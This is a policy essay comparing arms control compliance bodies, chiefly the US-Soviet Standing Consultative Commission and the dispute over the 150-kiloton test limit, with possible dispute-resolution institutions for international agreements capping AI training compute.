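# Treaty bodies for resolving technical compliance disputes as models for AI agreements

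## Compliance disputes and borderline AI development

Arms control treaties limit the weapons states may build, test or keep. The parties rarely trust one another, so many of these treaties provide for cases where one government suspects another of a breach. Some leave such complaints to ordinary diplomacy, while others create a standing body to handle them. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, and the states that banned chemical weapons later created a council that can vote.

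In recent years researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence, but none is in force. Several of the drafts would cap the computation used to train an AI model. Even a numerical limit like this can be hard to apply, because developers can make a model more capable with little or no additional training computation. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model's developers had complied.

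### What the parties can disagree about

In 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", a definition that still appears in work on the biological weapons ban, such as *The international settlement of disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*. The definition covers arms control disagreements about what happened and what the rule means. Arms control also raises the question of whether a small breach matters.

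The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile is an example of doubt about the facts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the ban. American officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, but Russia apparently insisted that those tests used a different missile. The United States never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the two missiles were the same. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) concludes that the two governments never agreed on the underlying facts.

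Countries can agree on the main fact and still dispute what a treaty term means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the "periphery" of a country, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Among other defences, the Soviet side offered a definition of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. More satellite pictures could not have settled that argument, because nobody disputed the radar's location.

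The military significance of the same radar was also in doubt. According to Podvig and Woolf, it was unsuitable for guiding missile defences and could not have contributed much to the defence of Soviet territory. The United States therefore needed no military response, but it had reason to wonder how the Soviet Union was treating its other promises, and it pressed the case hard. American negotiators generally aimed for treaties under which they could detect a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond, but they did not promise to overlook smaller ones. States sometimes do overlook them. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) describes a scale from minor or technical lapses to deliberate violations, and notes that in the early years of the chemical weapons ban its members did not label several minor lapses as non-compliance.

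Each kind of doubt needs a different remedy. Inspections and data can resolve doubts about facts. When a word is unclear, the parties need to agree on its meaning, which they may record in an agreed statement, a text on how they will apply a provision. Whether a small breach matters is a political judgement that measurement cannot settle.

### Who decides

Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Not every state can afford them, and those that have them often keep the results secret. Revill and colleagues point out that this secrecy allows others to call an accusation politically motivated, whatever its merits. They add that remote sensing works less well against chemical and biological weapons, because legitimate laboratories and weapons programmes can use the same equipment.

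Someone must then judge the evidence, and the main arrangements differ in who does so and whether the accused state can stop the process.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | The parties themselves, by agreement | Yes, by refusing to agree |
| Council with votes | The member states on the council | Not alone, though it can look for allies |
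| Independent technical staff | Specialists report what they found; states decide what follows | It cannot veto the findings, but it can refuse access |
| Court or arbitration | Judges or arbitrators | Usually, by refusing consent to the case |
| Each state judging for itself | Every government, on its own account | No, but the verdict does not bind it |

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, relied on consultative commissions to resolve disputes over their nuclear treaties, none of which created an outside organisation to judge them. Podvig and Woolf think this worked well for most questions, which were technical, because the two sides could share data and devise a compromise. The arrangement depended on both governments wanting the treaty to survive. Each government also analysed the evidence itself, and either could withdraw if talks failed.

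A council can reach a decision over the objection of the accused. The best-known example is the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 41 members can decide by vote. Such a council still needs facts, many of which come from technical staff. Revill and colleagues argue that specialists' findings carry weight when the staff are competent, impartial and adequately funded, and when they use validated methods and follow procedures that the parties have agreed. These conditions do not help if inspectors are denied access. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of storage sites requested by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

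Arms control makes strikingly little use of outside dispute resolution compared with other fields, according to *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The treaty banning nuclear tests allows disputes to be referred to the International Court of Justice, but only by mutual consent. States can also take a serious case to the UN Security Council. That route has a weakness for an AI agreement because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members, and either could veto enforcement measures against itself.

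### Training compute and the ways around it

Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations.

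Training compute has advantages as a basis for rules. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, notes that a developer roughly fixes the amount before training begins, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it allows comparison between organisations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so the limit is a proxy for something the parties cannot measure in advance.

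Training compute used to be a fairly good proxy for a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. More pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Four other techniques have since weakened the link between training compute and capability.

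**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model. It can teach the model a specialised task. It can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train the model to reason through hard problems. Developers often call this stage post-training.

Relatively little additional computation can produce large gains. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which Epoch believes OpenAI made from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training and letting the model think for longer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

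Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a model that it trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement took effect. One government could treat the fine-tuning as a separate run, far below the limit, while another could treat it as part of the original run, which would then total 5.01 × 10^24 FLOP. Both calculations are correct, but the governments disagree about what counts as a "training run", much as the superpowers disagreed about "periphery". A treaty could define the term, but its drafters would have to anticipate this kind of case.

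**Distillation** means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

Epoch AI counts three sources of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. Current policies typically count only the student's training. If an agreement did the same, a country could stay under the cap and still gain abilities that came from a training run far above it. If the agreement instead counted all of the teacher's training compute toward each student's total, a small student of a very large model would exceed the cap with almost no training of its own. The facts may also be hard to establish, because a developer that learned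 from a rival's model over the internet may not know how much compute the rival used, and outsiders may not know whose outputs the developer collected. On the related question of synthetic training data, the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate it, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

**Scaffolding** is software around a model, such as tools, memory, or a setup in which several copies work together. It lets the model act on the world and check its work without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

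A cap on training compute does not capture any of this, because the model's compute count is the same before and after. If a government saw a rival's permitted model match the capabilities of a forbidden one, it could complain that the agreement had failed in its purpose, but it could not point to a breach of the text.

**Run-time compute** is the computation a model uses to work on a task after training. A developer or user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. The usual measure is the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

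Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how token budgets affect models' performance on cybersecurity exercises. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about four hours when it could use 50 million. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming; on a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Still, an inspector and a rival could disagree about how capable the same model is if the inspector certified its performance on a small budget and the rival feared its performance on a large one.

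Run-time compute also makes the facts harder to establish, because developers use it to make training data. A data center generating text may be used to serve customers or to produce examples for training the next model.

### What remains to be settled

National technical means would help the parties to some extent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its rated speed, then 10,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly three days. A thousand of them, which satellites might well miss, need only about a month. Even when satellites find a data centre, their images do not show which model the chips are training or how.

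A better metric might help. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, together with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore not resolve the doubt about fine-tuning. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute; another user replied that the strongest models may have used more. By the same rough arithmetic as above, 10,000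 H100s would need nine or ten months for a 10^26 FLOP run.

Epoch AI suggests that compute limits can still help identify which models deserve a closer look, even though they don't predict exactly what each model can do. Somebody then has to examine those models and interpret the results. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects models to keep improving under a cap through better data and algorithms, and assumes, to be cautious, that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips. The main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation does to a state's reputation. That damage depends on other governments believing that there was a violation, which is uncertain in a borderline case.

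Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into three components: the rules, the technical means of checking them, and an institution that enforces the rules and resolves disputes. Their study covers only the technical means. The questions here concern the institution. Would an agreement limiting AI development need a standing body to rule on cases like these, or could clearer rules and each government's own judgement be enough? If it did need one, should the accused be able to block the ruling?

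## 1972–1980: the Standing Consultative Commission's first disputes

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. Their governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to oversee both. The fullest public account of its early work is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing with Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. The committee published it with a July 1979 State Department report on the eight compliance questions the United States had raised and the six the Soviet Union had raised.

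### What the agreements limited

The ABM Treaty limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles to two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Each side could also keep up to 15 launchers at test ranges. To prevent either side from disguising a nationwide missile defence as air defence, the treaty prohibited giving air-defence missiles and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode".

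The five-year Interim Agreement froze offensive forces. Neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. That left the Soviet Union with about 1,618 and the United States with 1,054, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by critics of the agreements. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but it had to scrap an older launcher for each one above 740. Neither side could convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones.

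The negotiators limited launchers, mostly silos and submarine tubes, because American intelligence could count them more easily than missiles. Launchers were a proxy, much as training compute is in the draft AI agreements, and a state could put a better missile in the same silo.

Both agreements relied on national technical means for verification, not inspectors, and prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded those means. However, neither side had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, and this exception caused several of the later arguments.

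The United States proposed a permanent forum for compliance questions in 1969, during the second week of the talks, and the Soviet Union agreed. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official history, explains that problems would "inevitably arise" and that a way to resolve them would make the agreements more durable. The negotiators had also left work unfinished. For example, the ABM Treaty required the parties to dismantle excess systems under "agreed procedures" that nobody had yet written.

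### The seven functions in Article XIII

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set out what the parties would do in the commission, and the Interim Agreement adopted the same list. They would:

- consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- provide, voluntarily, information that either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider unintended interference with national technical means;
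- consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems;
- consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Because the first function covered ambiguous situations, one government could ask about something unusual without alleging a breach, and the other could explain itself without admitting one. Graybeal testified that the parties used both parts of this function. The second function created no duty to answer, but it did produce information. For example, the United States described and photographed abandoned missile sites that it considered outside the agreement. The third function dealt with accidental interference, since a separate article already prohibited deliberate interference.

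The fifth function allowed the commission to write detailed rules, and Buchheim told the senators that this kind of implementation work took up the great majority of its time. The fourth, sixth and seventh allowed much wider discussion of strategy, but the two governments made little use of them apart from a 1977 review of the ABM Treaty. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, attributes this partly to a Soviet preference for keeping to technical details.

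The commission's listed functions did not include finding a party at fault or ordering a remedy. It consisted of two delegations, each taking instructions from its own capital.

### Sessions, secrecy and the decision to raise a case

Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, and whatever advisers it wanted. The American commissioners in the 1970s were civilians with military deputies, while the Soviet commissioners were generals. They first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973 and then held at least two sessions a year, and either side could ask for an extra one. When possible, they told each other in advance which subjects they would raise. Everard describes a Soviet delegation with little freedom, which delivered statements prepared in Moscow, sent the American answers home and waited for a reply. It also paid close attention to form. When Graybeal once asked the Soviets to host two meetings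 in a row because his usual room was unavailable, they suspected he was trying to change who spoke first.

The commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this did not let either commissioner stop his own government from releasing results. Washington also informed six congressional committees of any understandings reached. Both Graybeal and Buchheim thought that privacy made the exchanges franker. According to Buchheim, the Soviets tolerated even the word "cheating" in private but took it badly in public. One of the six Soviet complaints was about breaches of privacy. Moscow objected in early 1975 to press stories about supposed violations, and again in February 1978 when Washington released a paper on compliance. That release was an early step towards the public verdicts Washington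 has issued since 1984.

Several offices in Washington had to review a suspected violation before it was raised in Geneva, according to a Pentagon paper circulated with Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memo. Intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. If they thought there might be a problem, a working group from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff decided whether it was a compliance question. Important cases, and those on which the group disagreed, went to a more senior committee, the Verification Panel. The president made the final decision on whether to raise the matter, either in the commission or through diplomats.

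There were no written criteria for that decision. Buchheim said that a query had to relate to a term of an agreement, and that officials tried not to expose intelligence sources, annoy everyone with trivia, or spend more on watching something than it was worth. Beyond that, he thought the choice was, and should be, ad hoc.

The process could be slow. The Soviet Union first tested its SS-19 missile in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the missile's size in the commission until early 1975. A CIA official testified that analysts needed time to measure the missile, and Graybeal added that the government had also been debating how to approach the issue. The United States moved faster on a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which it noticed in October 1975 and raised in December.

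### The American complaints

The United States brought its first four cases to a special session that ran from 28 January to 13 February 1975.

In early 1973 the Soviet Union began building additional silos of an unfamiliar design. If they were for missiles, they broke the freeze on new ICBM launchers. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev that June, and Moscow replied that they were launch-control facilities, from which crews would command missiles in other silos. American analysts gradually agreed, but still worried that the Soviets might later convert the silos to hold missiles. Kissinger (1975) explained why in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a secret briefing for President Gerald Ford. The silos' communication lines suggested control posts, but their doors opened quickly and the Soviets had not destroyed the old control centres. If the pattern continued across the whole force,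 there could be about 150 of the new silos.

At the special session the United States asked the Soviet Union to destroy the old centres and redesign the doors. The Soviets answered that American satellites could already confirm the silos' purpose, and a year later they had still not agreed to any visible change. The United States closed the case in early 1977 because the silos were in use as control facilities, and said it would keep watching them. This settled the silos' purpose at the time, but detecting any later conversion would depend on continued monitoring.

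The dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, was about what counted as testing "in an ABM mode". During missile tests in 1973 and 1974 the United States detected signals like those of the SA-5's radar, and by early 1975 it was reasonably confident that the radar had been tracking strategic missiles in flight. This could have been a first step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, or ordinary range instrumentation, the precise tracking engineers need to evaluate a test.

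An American statement of April 1972 had listed tracking incoming missiles as a prohibited test, but had exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation. The Soviets denied any prohibited test and relied on that exemption. Graybeal later conceded that the American statement "may have hurt us". The activity nevertheless stopped within weeks of the American complaint. In April 1975 the United States announced that it assumed both sides now considered such use of an operational air-defence radar inconsistent with the treaty, and the Soviets called the issue settled. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets had by then carried out more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the data they wanted. The timing is consistent with the Soviets stopping because of the complaint or because they had the data. The State Department answered that a working defence would have required much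 more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system, and that it had seen neither.

The SS-19 dispute arose because the Interim Agreement distinguished "light" from "heavy" missiles without defining either. When the Soviets refused a definition, the American delegation declared on the last day of the talks that it would treat any missile "significantly" larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed. They then replaced the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100.

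The agreement limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15%. A silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would hold about 52% more. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the allowance covered only one dimension. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had exceeded the limit.

In the commission, the Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the parties had dealt with the matter in 1972. Kissinger told Ford that the United States had "little legal basis" for claiming a violation. The United States had raised the case mainly to prepare for a better definition in the next treaty, and in April 1975 the two sides moved the question to the SALT II negotiations. The SALT II treaty, which they signed in 1979 but never brought into force, defined the boundary between light and heavy missiles by weight. It made the SS-19 the upper limit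 for new light missiles, so the United States got a clear rule by accepting the missile it had complained about.

The fourth case concerned concealment. During 1974 the Soviets put canvas and netting over equipment at test sites, covered sections of submarines under construction, and built dummy submarines. The United States could still check compliance, but officials feared that the practice would spread. The Soviets denied any expanding pattern and pointed out that American shipyards used covers too. By April 1975 American analysts had concluded that some of the practices had ceased and that concealment was no longer expanding, so the United States closed the discussion. The Heritage Foundation reasonably asked whether some concealment was continuing. The exception for current construction practices made continued concealment hard to challenge, because a shipyard that had always covered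 its submarines could go on doing so.

### The Soviet complaints

Graybeal thought only one of the Soviet complaints was "real and legitimate". It concerned the shelters that American crews placed over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. These had long measured 300 or 700 square feet, but in 1973, while strengthening the silos, the crews began to use prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, and the Americans replied that the shelters only protected the work from the weather.

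The American reply closely resembled the Soviet defence of covered shipyards. In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification. The Soviets said the smaller ones still obstructed their view. In 1978 they added that shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles, which SALT II would count separately. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides banned them in a common understanding attached to SALT II. The United States never conceded a breach, but the Soviets got what they had asked for after about six years.

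The State Department report covers eight further cases on specific weapons and sites. The table sets out six of them, and the text after the table covers a Soviet question about American early-warning radars. The case about the late dismantling of Soviet missile launchers depends on rules that the commission wrote in 1974, which are described below.

| Case and who raised it | Words in doubt | Reply | Outcome |
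|---|---|---|---|
| Excess Soviet ABM test launchers, not fully dismantled as reported (US) | The dismantling procedures | The State Department mentions none | The US treated it as inaccurate reporting and asked for more care |
| New ABM radar on Kamchatka, 1975 (US) | "Current or additionally agreed test ranges" | A range with radars already existed there in 1972 | The Soviets acknowledged it as one of their two ABM test ranges, and the parties clarified how to establish others |
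| Net over a missile silo at a test range, 1977 (US) | "Deliberate concealment" | The agreement did not apply | The Soviets removed the net |
| 177 Atlas and Titan I launchers that the US had retired by the end of 1966 (USSR) | Whether the dismantling rules covered them | They were obsolete before the agreement | Talks ended in 1975; SALT II excluded the launchers |
| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, 1975 (USSR) | The limits on where ABM radars could stand | It served verification, space tracking and early warning | The US believed it had removed the concern |
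| Dismantling of an unfinished ABM site in Montana (USSR) | One detail of the procedures | The US showed photographs from before and after | Apparently resolved |

In October 1978 the Soviets also asked whether the new American PAVE PAWS early-warning radars could support a nationwide missile defence. The United States supplied technical information, and the Soviets "took note". An early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk later posed a much harder problem.

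Some of these complaints were probably tactical. Buchheim said the Soviets made sure that the time spent on compliance was divided roughly equally between the two sides' activities. Graybeal thought they had raised the Atlas and Titan sites, some of which private owners had bought, partly to balance the American complaints. No Soviet official testified, so these are only American views of Soviet motives. Even a tactical complaint could be useful, because the United States had to explain its own conduct in the detail it expected from Moscow.

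### How single cases became rules

The SS-19 dispute had shown the weakness of a statement made by one side, and the Kamchatka case showed the weakness of relying on the other side's silence. Before signing the ABM Treaty, the United States had given the Soviets a list of both countries' test ranges that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. Graybeal warned the senators not to treat such silence as agreement. An agreed statement, by contrast, bound both governments, as did the procedures they negotiated in the commission.

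The most detailed example was the pair of protocols on dismantling, one for offensive weapons and one for ABM systems. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) contains the minutes of the negotiation's last night. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June 1974 the Soviet deputy commissioner telephoned Graybeal to report new instructions from Moscow. The two sides settled the remaining paragraph, about which shipyards could dismantle submarines, and initialled the texts early the next morning. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed them in Moscow on 3 July.

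The offensive protocol began with the principle that making a dismantled launcher usable again should not take substantially less time than building a new one. It then set out steps that a satellite could observe. For a silo, the owner had to remove the missiles and launch equipment, then dismantle or destroy the doors, door rails, launch tube and other fittings. The hole had to stay open for six months before anyone could fill it with earth. Work had to start no later than the day the replacement submarine first left harbour under its own power, and finish within four months. Work on submarines could take up to six months, and their missile hatches had to stay open throughout. Twice a year, each side reported the launchers it had dismantled and those it was still dismantling.

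The Soviets committed the clearest breach of the decade under these rules. They had to dismantle 51 launchers by early 1976 and missed the deadline for 41. They admitted this before the United States could raise it and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished. The State Department reported that they kept both commitments, but the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that American intelligence found the work was not finished until October. The published hearing, with many passages deleted, does not fully settle when the work was finished.

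Graybeal called the missed deadline a "clear violation" of the procedures, the only violation he knew of. A CIA official, Raymond McCrory, saw no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether failing to follow the procedures wasn't at least a technical breach of the agreement they implemented, and McCrory left that question to the lawyers. The CIA's internal memo *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues* shows officials making a similar distinction about dismantling. They judged the "major requirements" met but wanted to discuss the details at the next session, and they had not told Moscow that it was in full compliance.

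The deadline made the lateness undeniable and gave the parties a specific problem to correct. The reporting requirement also helped. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviets to report six new submarine launchers above the threshold of 740. The Soviets reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed that figure.

Precise rules also had drawbacks. Graybeal complained that intelligence agencies spent effort checking the last details of almost completely dismantled sites. He also thought the negotiators had been wise not to define "tested in an ABM mode" numerically, because an exact limit would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it. Kissinger made the same argument to Ford about rules for counting missiles with several warheads. Detailed rules worked well for dismantling, where the parties knew every component of the silo in advance, but were less suited to the radar tests, where the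 same activity could serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose.

### The charge that the commission excused breaches

Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of having "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated their treaties. Senator Gordon Humphrey argued that the control silos had first appeared in 1970, but that the United States did not question them until 1973 or resolve the matter until 1977, when it simply accepted the Soviet position.

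Everard replies that American analysts had at first counted the early control silos as missile silos, and that Washington questioned the additional ones within about six months of their appearance in 1973. The Pentagon paper that Connor circulated supports this account. American intelligence had also independently come to believe the Soviet explanation, and if it was true, accepting it was not a concession. But Humphrey was right that the case took almost four years to close after the first American protest.

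Buchheim argued that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice or later information had removed the concern, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. Graybeal said that Laird had "stretched the facts". Both men were defending their own work. Kissinger's briefing is better evidence on this point because he wrote it in secret for the president, and he too reported no violations of the agreements' basic provisions. But he also wanted to deny Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic, material for attacking the next agreement. Officials who needed a treaty to survive had a reason to interpret doubtful conduct generously.

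At the hearing, Senator John Glenn argued that after working so hard to sell SALT II, no administration would want to report a major violation soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an unanswered suspicion would "fester" and undermine the treaty. Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific accusations from critics but only general assurances from the government, because the proceedings were private and the dismantling procedures were secret at Soviet request. This secrecy made the settlements hard to defend, though it may have helped the commissioners reach them.

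The Heritage Foundation conceded that several of the disputed acts were legal, but argued that even small evasions showed how Moscow would treat the next agreement. Graybeal shared much of this view of the Soviets. He expected them to press an agreement to its limits, and he told the senators that the "spirit" of an agreement was an American invention that meant little to the Soviets. But he concluded that the United States should rely only on what both sides had agreed in writing, and should raise its doubts as soon as it had the facts straight.

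## 1974–1990: the dispute over the 150-kiloton test limit

On 3 July 1974, the day Kissinger and Gromyko signed the dismantling protocols, the two governments also signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, more than 11 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was meant to restrain the development of very powerful warheads. Both countries had conducted many larger tests over the previous decade, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House fact sheet. A companion treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Neither government ratified the treaties until 1990, but in 1976 each announced it would observe the limit.

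The 150-kiloton limit seemed to leave little room for dispute compared with terms such as a "heavy" missile or a test "in an ABM mode". The United States and the Soviet Union both defined a kiloton as 10^12 calories, though they may have differed slightly over which part of the energy to count.

### Tolerance for slight breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict the yield of a device exactly, so a test planned at 150 kilotons could turn out larger. The two governments discussed this problem in autumn 1974 and spring 1976, according to a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They agreed that each would make every effort to comply, and that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

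The understanding set no maximum size for a slight breach. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American negotiator not to commit to any figure. He also wanted the Senate told that Washington would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The United States would plan its own tests up to 150 kilotons, which made some accidental breaches likely.

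The understanding was a sensible way to stop an engineering error from becoming a diplomatic crisis. A stated margin of, for example, 20 kilotons would probably have made 170 kilotons the effective limit. But the words "slight" and "unintended" made compliance with a numerical limit partly a matter of judgement, and no instrument could detect intent. The understanding also covered only errors in predicting the yield of one's own tests, not errors in measuring the other side's, which caused most of the dispute.

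### From a seismic reading to a yield

The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it relied on seismometers, often thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends compressional waves, called P waves, through the body of the Earth. Analysts measure the height of the wave on the recording, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. They then convert this to a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

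magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Both depend on the test site. The American site in Nevada lies in a geologically young region, above hot and perhaps partly molten rock that absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger reading in Kazakhstan, which gives that site a higher a. The slope, b, comes from fitting a line to each site's explosions, so it also depends on the rocks around them and how well the shock passed into those rocks.

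The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reproduce coefficients that Adushkin published in 1996, after the yields at both sites had become known:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(yield)

Suppose that seismometers record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.13. On the Semipalatinsk line, 6.13 minus 4.45 is 1.68, and dividing by 0.77 gives 2.18, the logarithm of about 150. The test was at the limit. On the Nevada line, 6.13 minus 3.87 is 2.26, and dividing by 0.86 gives 2.63, the logarithm of about 425. The same reading now indicates a test at almost three times the limit. (The published lines describe explosions below 150 kilotons, so the second figure stretches the Nevada line beyond its data.)

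Because the 150-kiloton limit was a precise number, both governments agreed on what it meant and argued instead over how to measure the yield of a test. A cap on training compute might lead to a similar dispute if rivals had to estimate each other's compute from outside.

In the 1970s American analysts had no formula relating seismic magnitude to yield at Semipalatinsk, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few tests. They instead subtracted a correction, called the bias, from the Soviet magnitudes and applied a formula based on American explosions and French ones in the Sahara. Near the limit, changing the bias by 0.1 changed the estimated yield by about a third. The government kept the constants in its formula secret, so outsiders could not easily check its estimates.

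### The accusation and the dissent

After the limit took effect at the end of March 1976, the largest tests at Semipalatinsk at first registered a magnitude of about 5.8, but within a few years the maximum had risen to about 6.2. Some American officials and commentators reasoned that the Soviets must have been testing at the limit in the first two years and above it afterwards. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan told Congress, in one of the public compliance reports begun in 1984, that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

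Many seismologists disagreed. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the government had known about the bias since the early 1970s, refused to accept it until 1977, and then chosen a value that was too small. Jack Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey who had helped discover the bias, and Gerald Marsh was a defence analyst. They put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the right one for Semipalatinsk at 0.45. Under their formula for large Nevada explosions, a magnitude of 6.2 means about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the official one and 173 with theirs.

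Their best evidence came from surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did. A correction of about 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them, and their travel times independently supported the same value.

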